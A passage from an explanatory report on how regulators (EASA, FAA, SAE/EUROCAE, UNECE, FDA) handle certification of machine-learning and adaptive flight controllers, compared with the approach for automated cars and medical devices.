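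Weights that change in flight also cause a problem with configuration control, the practice of recording which version of everything the regulator approved. DO-178C lets a manufacturer keep gains and similar numbers in a separate data file, provided that engineers verify the file and control its versions. The weights at take-off could be stored in such a file. Once the network adapted, however, the aircraft would be flying with weights that nobody had verified, and two aircraft with the same software part number would have different weights.

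### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, March 2024) sets out a method for trained networks called learning assurance. The method aims to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the resulting model also works on data it has not seen.

The usual development process is drawn as a V, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA's version for machine learning is a W. Engineers go down from requirements through data to training, and up to tests of the trained model. They then go down again to convert the model for the flight computer, and up through integration to the complete system.

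Engineers first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model has to work, and collect three separate data sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the model, and the test set for the final check. If the model fails that check and the engineers change it, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

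| Step | What engineers check | What surrounds the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Learning curves and results on the validation set | Nothing |
| Trained-model verification | Accuracy on the test set, stability under small input changes, robustness in adverse conditions | Nothing |
| Implementation | Whether conversion to flight software or hardware changed the model, with the main tests repeated | Nothing, apart from the software or chip that runs the model |
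| Integration, first environment | The requirements for the model and its supporting software | The flight computer |
| Integration, second environment | The same requirements | The subsystem, with representative connections to sensors and other equipment |
| Final requirements verification | The model as part of the complete system | The whole system |

The last row is the only whole-system step, and EASA adds nothing specific to learning there. It considers conventional methods such as ARP4754B sufficient.

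Most of the evidence about the model itself comes from replay tests, because its test set is fixed and cannot react to the model's output. The two integration environments are a minimum, and EASA does not specify that either must close the loop through a simulated aircraft. The lack of a closed-loop requirement matters less for a camera system that detects runways than for a flight controller. EASA mostly has detection systems in mind. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists uses such as detecting traffic, runways and obstacles, but no flight control laws.

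EASA also asks for evidence that the tests cover all pairs of operating parameters, such as every combination of altitude band and speed band. Testing three-way combinations, as Thompson and colleagues did, would catch some faults that testing pairs would miss.

### A bound on the error in service

One objective in the W-shaped process asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory:

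gap < √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n]

Here n is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension d measures how many different patterns the type of model can fit, and usually grows with the number of weights.

For a tiny model with d = 7, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most about 0.08. A model that was wrong on 2 percent of its training examples could be wrong on up to about 10 percent in service. For d = 100,000 and a million examples, the bound is 0.55, which is too loose to be useful. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the amount of data is unreasonably large, and suggests bounds based on a large test set instead.

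The calculation also assumes that the data in service resemble the data in development. A stabilator jam changes the data, and adaptation changes the model, so engineers no longer know the development error of the model in flight.

### EASA's exclusion of learning in flight

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers only "offline learning processes where the model is 'frozen' at the time of approval". Applicants must confirm that their system cannot learn online, which EASA also calls continual or adaptive learning. EASA will not accept applications with this capability "at this stage".

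The wording rules out the ability to learn in flight as well as the use of that ability. An installed network that learned with its output disconnected, as in the NF-15B flights of 2003, would therefore probably fail the check, but recording flight data for later training on the ground would not fail it.

The technical steps EASA describes also exclude adaptive networks. When engineers convert a trained model for the flight computer, EASA expects them to turn the weights into constants and remove the parts needed only for learning. This would remove an adaptive network's update rule.

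Even if the exclusion were deleted, the W-shaped process would not fit an NF-15B-style network, because such a network has no training set. The nearest equivalent is the set of flight histories it might learn from. One existing EASA objective could be adapted. It requires applicants to analyse whether the learning algorithm gives stable results when they change the starting values or add noise to the training data. Engineers could apply the same analysis to an adaptive network's update rule in closed-loop runs.

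Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept networks only up to level C if they learned from labelled examples, and up to level D if they learned without labels. Issue 02 also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, so it would exclude the controller on the Delft Citation even if the controller's weights were frozen.

### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is now turning it into rules. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into a general framework and changes to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA lists the regulation on initial airworthiness, which governs the approval of new aircraft designs, among the rules to amend.

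EASA published the general framework as a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened a three-month consultation. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as technical guidance for the industry on meeting those requirements.

The proposal keeps the ban on learning in flight. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that continuous or online learning during operations is "not permitted in certified environments". Manufacturers are expected to train models offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. EASA describes this restriction and the initial limit on criticality as a deliberate boundary within which innovation can develop.

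When the consultation opened, Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) did not list that proposal among recent publications in its paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. That month, Ryan (2026) described the agency in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* as still "moving toward" requirements for specific areas.

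EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow adaptive networks, because a controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then fly with frozen weights, as the AI agents on the X-62A did.

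### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

Regulators usually rely on industry standards for the detailed methods. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It would fit between the existing standards for the whole system (ARP4754B) and for the software and hardware that run the model (DO-178C and DO-254), which would all continue to apply.

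In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE presented the scope of the first issue, based on the seventh draft, as "Non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", up to level C. Supervised learning is learning from labelled examples. The committee says it prevents online learning to limit risk. It also treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. An adaptive network does not fit this division because it could be correct when approved and incorrect after an hour of unusual flying.

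The standard, ED-324, is late. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's WG-114 page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting scheduled for 7 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due by the end of June 2027. The committee intends to cover more techniques in a second issue, including reinforcement learning, but has not promised to include learning in flight.

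### The FAA's position

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the distinction between learned and learning AI one of its guiding principles. Engineers can complete the safety assurance of a learned system before approval and repeat it for each new version. A learning system changes after approval, so its assurance would have to continue in service. The FAA plans to proceed in steps, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience, and to rely on industry standards where it can.

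The roadmap does not give applicants a method of compliance. The committee presented its draft standard at an FAA technical meeting in August 2025, but the presentation did not make it FAA policy. The FAA can set special conditions for an individual aircraft type when the existing rules do not cover a design feature. An applicant with an adaptive network could ask for them, but would have to propose most of the method and evidence itself.

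| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Learning during operation | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 (EASA) | Published guidance | Excluded; the applicant confirms the system cannot do it | Up to level C, or D without labelled data |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Not permitted in certified environments | Limited at first |
| ARP6983/ED-324 (SAE International and EUROCAE) | Draft | Excluded; "non-adaptive" models only | Up to level C |
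| FAA roadmap | Published plan | A separate category that needs continuing assurance | Lower-risk uses first |

### What an applicant can use today

An applicant with an adaptive network can use the conventional standards for much of the work. ARP4761A covers the hazards, ARP4754B covers the system requirements and flight tests, and DO-178C covers the code of the update rule, the weight limits and the run-time monitor. However, there is no accepted way to show that weights the network has not yet learned will be safe. In Europe, EASA has said it will not accept such an application at present.

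Calling the network an adaptive control law instead of AI is unlikely to help. Waller defines machine learning as algorithms "whose performance improves as they are exposed to data", which could include even the few adaptive parameters that NASA flew on the F/A-18 without a neural network. An applicant would be wise to agree on the classification with the regulator before building anything.

A manufacturer could instead freeze the weights, training separate networks for several kinds of jam and selecting one in flight, much as gain scheduling selects stored gains. The aircraft would then be prepared only for failures the engineers had foreseen, which defeats the main purpose of adaptation.

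Europe limits even frozen networks to level C, but a function whose failure could destroy an airliner needs level A. ARP4754B allows engineers, under strict conditions, to develop one part of a critical function to a lower level if an independent part can prevent the catastrophe. A run-time monitor might serve as that independent part, but EASA currently allows no such reduction for items inside the part of the system that contains the network. The limit is less of an obstacle on the lightest aeroplanes, for which FAA guidance has accepted level C software even where a failure would be catastrophic.

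Another option is to update the network between flights. The aircraft records data, engineers use it to retrain the network on the ground, and the manufacturer issues the new version as a controlled change. This could compensate for slow changes, such as wear in an actuator, but not for a jam, which needs a correction within seconds.

Research flights remain possible because they do not need the same approval as a commercial product. NASA cleared the NF-15B through its own safety reviews, with limits on speed and manoeuvres, and the pilot could return to flying an undamaged aircraft. The flights provided useful evidence about the technology but set no precedent for civil certification.

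### Other ways to build the argument

Researchers have looked for alternatives to tracing every line of code to a requirement. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), written for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues identify the basic obstacle as civil certification's assumption that engineers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. The FAA study by Wilkinson and colleagues raised the related problem of the learning history, which a manufacturer can at least shorten by resetting the network's weights before every flight.

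The Overarching Properties, which NASA, the FAA and industry specialists developed, replace the long lists of objectives with three properties. Applied to an adaptive network, they would require the following:

- Intent: the written description of the behaviour matches what the aircraft needs. For example, it covers the pilot-induced oscillations that the NF-15B's tracking requirements missed.
- Correctness: the network does what the description states in all foreseeable operating conditions, which include the weights it might have learned.
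- Innocuity: anything the network does beyond the description has no unacceptable effect. The resonance that began to appear after the NF-15B's second frequency sweep would be a matter for this property.

None of the three requires tracing each weight to a requirement, so they suit learned functions better than DO-178C does. But they do not specify how much evidence is enough, so the applicant and the regulator have to agree on that for each project.

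Engineers can organise such evidence in an assurance case. They state a claim, divide it into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The requirement divided earlier between proof, tests and a monitor could form a small assurance case. Its main claim would be that the pitch-rate error never exceeds 6 degrees per second after a jam. One defeater would be that the proof and the simulations share an estimate of feedback strength, which could be wrong. Engineers would need flight data to check that estimate.

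The conventional standards only imply an argument of this kind, and a written case makes it easier for a regulator to challenge. A written case can also look more convincing than it is, because the people who write it want the claim to be true. It is therefore sensible to pay an independent reviewer to look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Neither method reduces the evidence needed to show a low failure rate, and neither would satisfy EASA while the ban on online learning remains.

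### Should critical functions adapt at all?

The regulators' position is cautious but not final. EASA qualifies its position with "at this stage", and the joint committee's restriction applies only to its first issue. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a firmer position in Halldale's article. It wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions. This objection applies more strongly to a large trained network than to the NF-15B's network, where an engineer can explain what each of the 23 weights does.

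The weights in an adaptive network change how strongly the controller reacts to every later error. The NF-15B's stability margins therefore changed during the flight, while those of a fixed controller at the same flight condition would not have. Supporters of adaptive control can point out that certified autopilots already contain numbers that depend on the flight so far, such as the error integral in a conventional controller, and that an adaptive network only has a few more of them. That comparison is fair for the software, but it understates the difference for the aircraft because the integral only adds to the command.

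One weakness of the stepwise approach is that low-risk uses will provide almost no experience of severe damage, which is when adaptation is most valuable. They could still provide evidence that research programmes lack. Engineers could monitor a network that makes small adjustments to save fuel, with too little authority to endanger the aircraft, and learn over thousands of hours whether its weights drift.

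The best argument for keeping adaptation out of critical functions compares its benefit with the risk it adds. Suppose jams too severe for the conventional controller occur once in a billion flight hours, and a network would save half of those aircraft. It would then prevent one loss in two billion hours. If the network is engaged throughout every flight, it must cause fewer losses than that on healthy aircraft to reduce losses overall. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing alone would take six billion hours without a failure. If severe jams were a thousand times as common, six million hours would be enough, and the case for the network would be much stronger.

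Peterson and colleagues suggest reversing the arrangement, so that the network takes over only when the conventional controller fails. This would reduce the added risk and would be the easiest version of adaptive control to defend to a regulator. However, current European guidance also excludes this version, because the system could still learn in flight.

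## How road vehicles and medical devices handle the same gap

Makers of cars and medical devices also test learned software by itself and then have to show that the whole vehicle or treatment is safe, but they organise the evidence differently from aircraft makers. Car standards separate the possible causes of a dangerous error, and the US medical regulator can approve some changes to a device before the manufacturer makes them.

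### Three causes of a missed pedestrian

If a car fails to brake because its camera network misses a pedestrian, the cause may be a damaged memory chip that altered one of the network's weights, low sun that blinded a working camera, or training data with too few pictures of people in wheelchairs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a separate document for each kind of cause, although they overlap.

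ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a damaged chip or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how hard it would be for people to control. Together, the ratings give an integrity level from A to D. An event with the highest rating on all three gets level D, and one that is a single step lower on one rating gets level C. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the standard explicitly requires evidence about software components, including their safety requirements, unit verification and integration tests.

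ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when nothing is broken, such as low sun. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes these as hazards from "correct but inadequate function". Pilot B's roll oscillation on the NF-15B would fall into this category, because the dead zone worked as designed but was too wide for formation flying. Aviation engineers look for such problems when they validate the requirements, while carmakers have a separate process for finding them.

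ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, so it would cover a training set that lacks pictures of wheelchairs. Its scope includes inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components (ISO, 2024). Its testing chapters progress from the AI component to integration and then safety validation, and a later chapter covers retraining and renewed approval. ISO already plans to revise the document.

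Engineers do not always need all three standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) leaves out ISO 21448 in its case study of software that estimates a battery's remaining charge, because the system has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar. Leaving it out would be a mistake for an adaptive flight controller, even though its sensors are also fairly simple, because many of the NF-15B's handling problems came from software that worked as designed.

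### From the component's error rate to the vehicle's risk

Engineers who divide the causes this way must still relate the component's errors to the risk for the vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that they have already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error limits for the AI component. The paper argues that they have not done so for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in certain conditions but may prompt the driver to take over.

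A component test's error rate is hard to translate into a rate of braking failures because the test gives the same error rate whether or not the misses are independent. In a hypothetical example, a network misses a pedestrian in 1 of every 1,000 images, and the car fails to brake in time only if the network misses the same person in ten images in a row. If the misses were independent, this would happen once in 10³⁰ encounters. If whatever causes one miss, such as unusual clothing, also causes the next nine, it would happen once in 1,000 encounters.

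Errors in an adaptive flight controller are even less likely to be independent, because one wrong correction changes the weights that produce the next. Limits on the network's errors therefore have to cover their duration and size as well as their frequency.

### The UN scheme for automated driving

The United Nations takes a different approach, relying mostly on evidence about the complete vehicle and its manufacturer. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which apply to cars at Level 3 and above. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

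The evidence comes from several sources:

- **Audit:** auditors examine the manufacturer's safety management, from development to the end of the system's life.
- **Safety case:** the manufacturer writes an assurance case for the safety of the system, and the authority reviews it.
- **Tests:** the manufacturer uses simulation, a test track and public roads.
- **Confirmatory tests:** the authority's assessor checks selected claims independently.
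- **Service:** the manufacturer monitors the cars after sale and reports significant safety events.

The assessor can choose situations for the confirmatory tests based on the safety case. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) adds that some of these tests may be virtual, but the situations tested this way should be within the capability of the simulation toolchain (the simulator and its supporting programs and data).

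Manufacturers therefore have to show that the toolchain itself is credible. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, written by a company that sells driving simulators, summarises what the draft global regulation required. The manufacturer documents where the simulation applies, its assumptions and limitations, the sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error. It also has to explain any differences between simulated and real results. This resembles NASA's standard for judging simulations, but here the documentation is part of the case for approval. The idea is not entirely new, since UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver-assistance systems, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum.)

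According to the session records published with UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the new rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests. This makes sense for a car that will meet situations nobody listed, but two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, found that some requirements had no matching method of assessment. UNECE's members are preparing guidance to make assessments more consistent, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is due for possible adoption in March 2027.

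The UK also considered whether an authority could approve the driving system separately from the car, to avoid repeating the whole assessment for every model. Its paper found that the requirements would be hard to divide between the supplier and the carmaker, and proposed that validation still take place in vehicles.

### Where the UN rules stand

The June vote covered two legal texts with nearly the same technical content. UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they will recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

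Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

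Countries are also developing their own rules. In July 2026, China published a mandatory standard that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. That same month, the US road safety regulator invited comments on an update to its voluntary guidance on automated driving, according to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs.

The UN scheme does not provide for cars that learn while driving. A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs states that regulated safety systems do not train in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate again and release as a controlled software update. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends that AI updates not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, an expert at a UN meeting around 2021 raised learning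 in individual cars, rather than across the whole fleet, as an issue for regulators.

In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a manufacturer manages its AI, including its data, testing and changes, so that authorities would not have to re-approve the AI after every model update. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a similar but more specific arrangement for medical devices.

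### Approving a change before making it

A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new application to the FDA. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes certain changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in December 2022.

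The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides a plan for AI software into three parts. Take an invented network that measures heart function from ultrasound images, whose manufacturer expects to support a new probe:

1. The *description of modifications* specifies what may change. The manufacturer may retrain the network on images from the new probe, but the patients and the medical purpose stay the same.
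2. The *modification protocol* specifies how to make and validate each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release of the update. Here, the average error must stay below 5 percentage points on 500 patients whose images the engineers did not use for training.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. One risk is that retraining for the new probe makes the network worse with the old one, so the protocol also needs a test with the old probe.

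If the retrained network misses a pass mark, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020 with such a plan. The software helps people take ultrasound pictures of the heart. It analyses the live image and guides the user in moving the probe, which changes the next image. A test on stored images would therefore be a replay test. The manufacturer also tested the complete loop by having eight nurses without ultrasound expertise scan patients with the software. Five cardiologists judged whether the pictures were good enough for diagnosis, and the FDA concluded that the software enabled the nurses to take such pictures.

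### Batch updates and learning on the device

In a batch update, engineers finish a new version, test it and then release it. The weights on every device may change by next year, but the manufacturer can always identify which version a patient has and how it performed in tests. When a device learns on its own, it uses new weights as soon as they exist. The FDA's guidance allows plans to include automatic changes, and changes that differ between hospitals or patients, but the manufacturer still has to specify how it will validate them.

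Medicine has an authorised controller that adapts during use. In May 2023, the FDA cleared the iLet, an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The user enters only a body weight to start it, and the pump then adjusts its doses to that person using regular glucose readings. Its adaptive control algorithm does not use a neural network. The FDA cleared the rule for adapting, since nobody could know in advance which doses the pump would settle on for each user.

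The evidence came from people using the complete system. Russell, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, gave the bionic pancreas to 219 people for 13 weeks. Their average glycated haemoglobin, a measure of blood sugar over several months, fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent. It stayed at 7.7 percent in a comparison group.

This is the closest parallel to an adaptive flight controller, but every participant in the trial had the condition that the pump adapts to, so the trial provided up to about 478,000 hours of relevant use. If a control surface jams once in 100,000 flight hours, the same number of hours in ordinary aircraft would include only about five jams. Insulin also acts over minutes and hours, which often leaves time for an alarm and for the user to make a correction.

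### The three fields compared

| | Civil aviation | Road vehicles under the UN scheme | US medical devices with a change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change after approval | New versions, through controlled changes; EASA excludes learning in flight | New versions, through controlled updates; no training in the field | The changes listed in the plan, usually in batches |
| Who checks each change | The manufacturer, with the regulator's approval for major changes | The manufacturer, with the authority's approval if a certified function changes significantly | The manufacturer, using methods and pass marks that the FDA reviewed beforehand |
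| What links component tests to whole-system evidence | Requirements traced from aircraft to code, with tests at each level | A safety case supported by simulation, track and road tests | The tests in the plan, with studies of the device and its users where needed |
| What is monitored in service | Failures, malfunctions and incidents | Driving performance and significant safety events | Malfunctions and injuries, plus any measures in the plan |

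### What an adaptive flight controller could borrow

A change plan would suit adjustments between flights, such as changing the width of the NF-15B's roll dead zone. The description could allow any width from 2 to 6 degrees per second (these numbers are invented). The protocol could require the two sets of simulations described earlier, one to check for drift and one for small oscillations. The impact assessment would have to cover the effect of a narrower dead zone on everything the network learns afterwards, so engineers would also need to repeat the tests of different starting weights and manoeuvre orders. They could finish all this before the next flight, and the regulator would not have to review each new width.

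The network's weights may change many times a second during a flight, which is too fast for any such check. A plan for these changes would have to define the whole range of weights the network may reach, and the manufacturer would have to validate that range before approval with the proofs and closed-loop tests already described. The only check left in flight would be an automatic run-time monitor, which can reject a dangerous command but cannot repeat the validation for each new set of weights.

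The manufacturer could therefore ask the regulator to approve the update rule, its limits and the monitor together, much as the FDA cleared the iLet's rule for adapting. This would still not be possible in Europe, where EASA currently excludes learning in flight.

The UN's demand for credible simulation could transfer to avionics with little change. A manufacturer would state which failures, speeds and altitudes its simulation represents well, and would seek approval only for those. If flight tests had confirmed the simulation for stabilator jams of up to 4 degrees, a simulated success at 10 degrees would need separate evidence. This would make clear what the evidence covers, but it would also restrict how far the manufacturer could claim that the network copes with unforeseen damage.

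In-service monitoring of road vehicles could partly transfer to avionics. A European Commission study presented in October 2026 looked for warning signs in driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Similar warning signs in an adaptive flight controller might be shrinking stability margins, network weights that reach their limits, or frequent interventions by the monitor. They would be most useful for detecting slow drift in healthy aircraft.

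Experience with failures would accumulate slowly. At the rate of one jam in 100,000 hours, a fleet of 500 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would have about 15 jams a year. If jams too severe for the conventional controller occurred once in a billion hours, the fleet would average one about every 670 years. Monitoring could improve estimates for the milder jams, but tests and analysis before approval would have to provide nearly all the evidence for the severe ones.

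Aircraft cannot handle a failure the way road vehicles do. If the driver of a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, China's new standard requires the car to try to stop at the roadside, or at least in its lane. An aircraft with a jammed stabilator has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.
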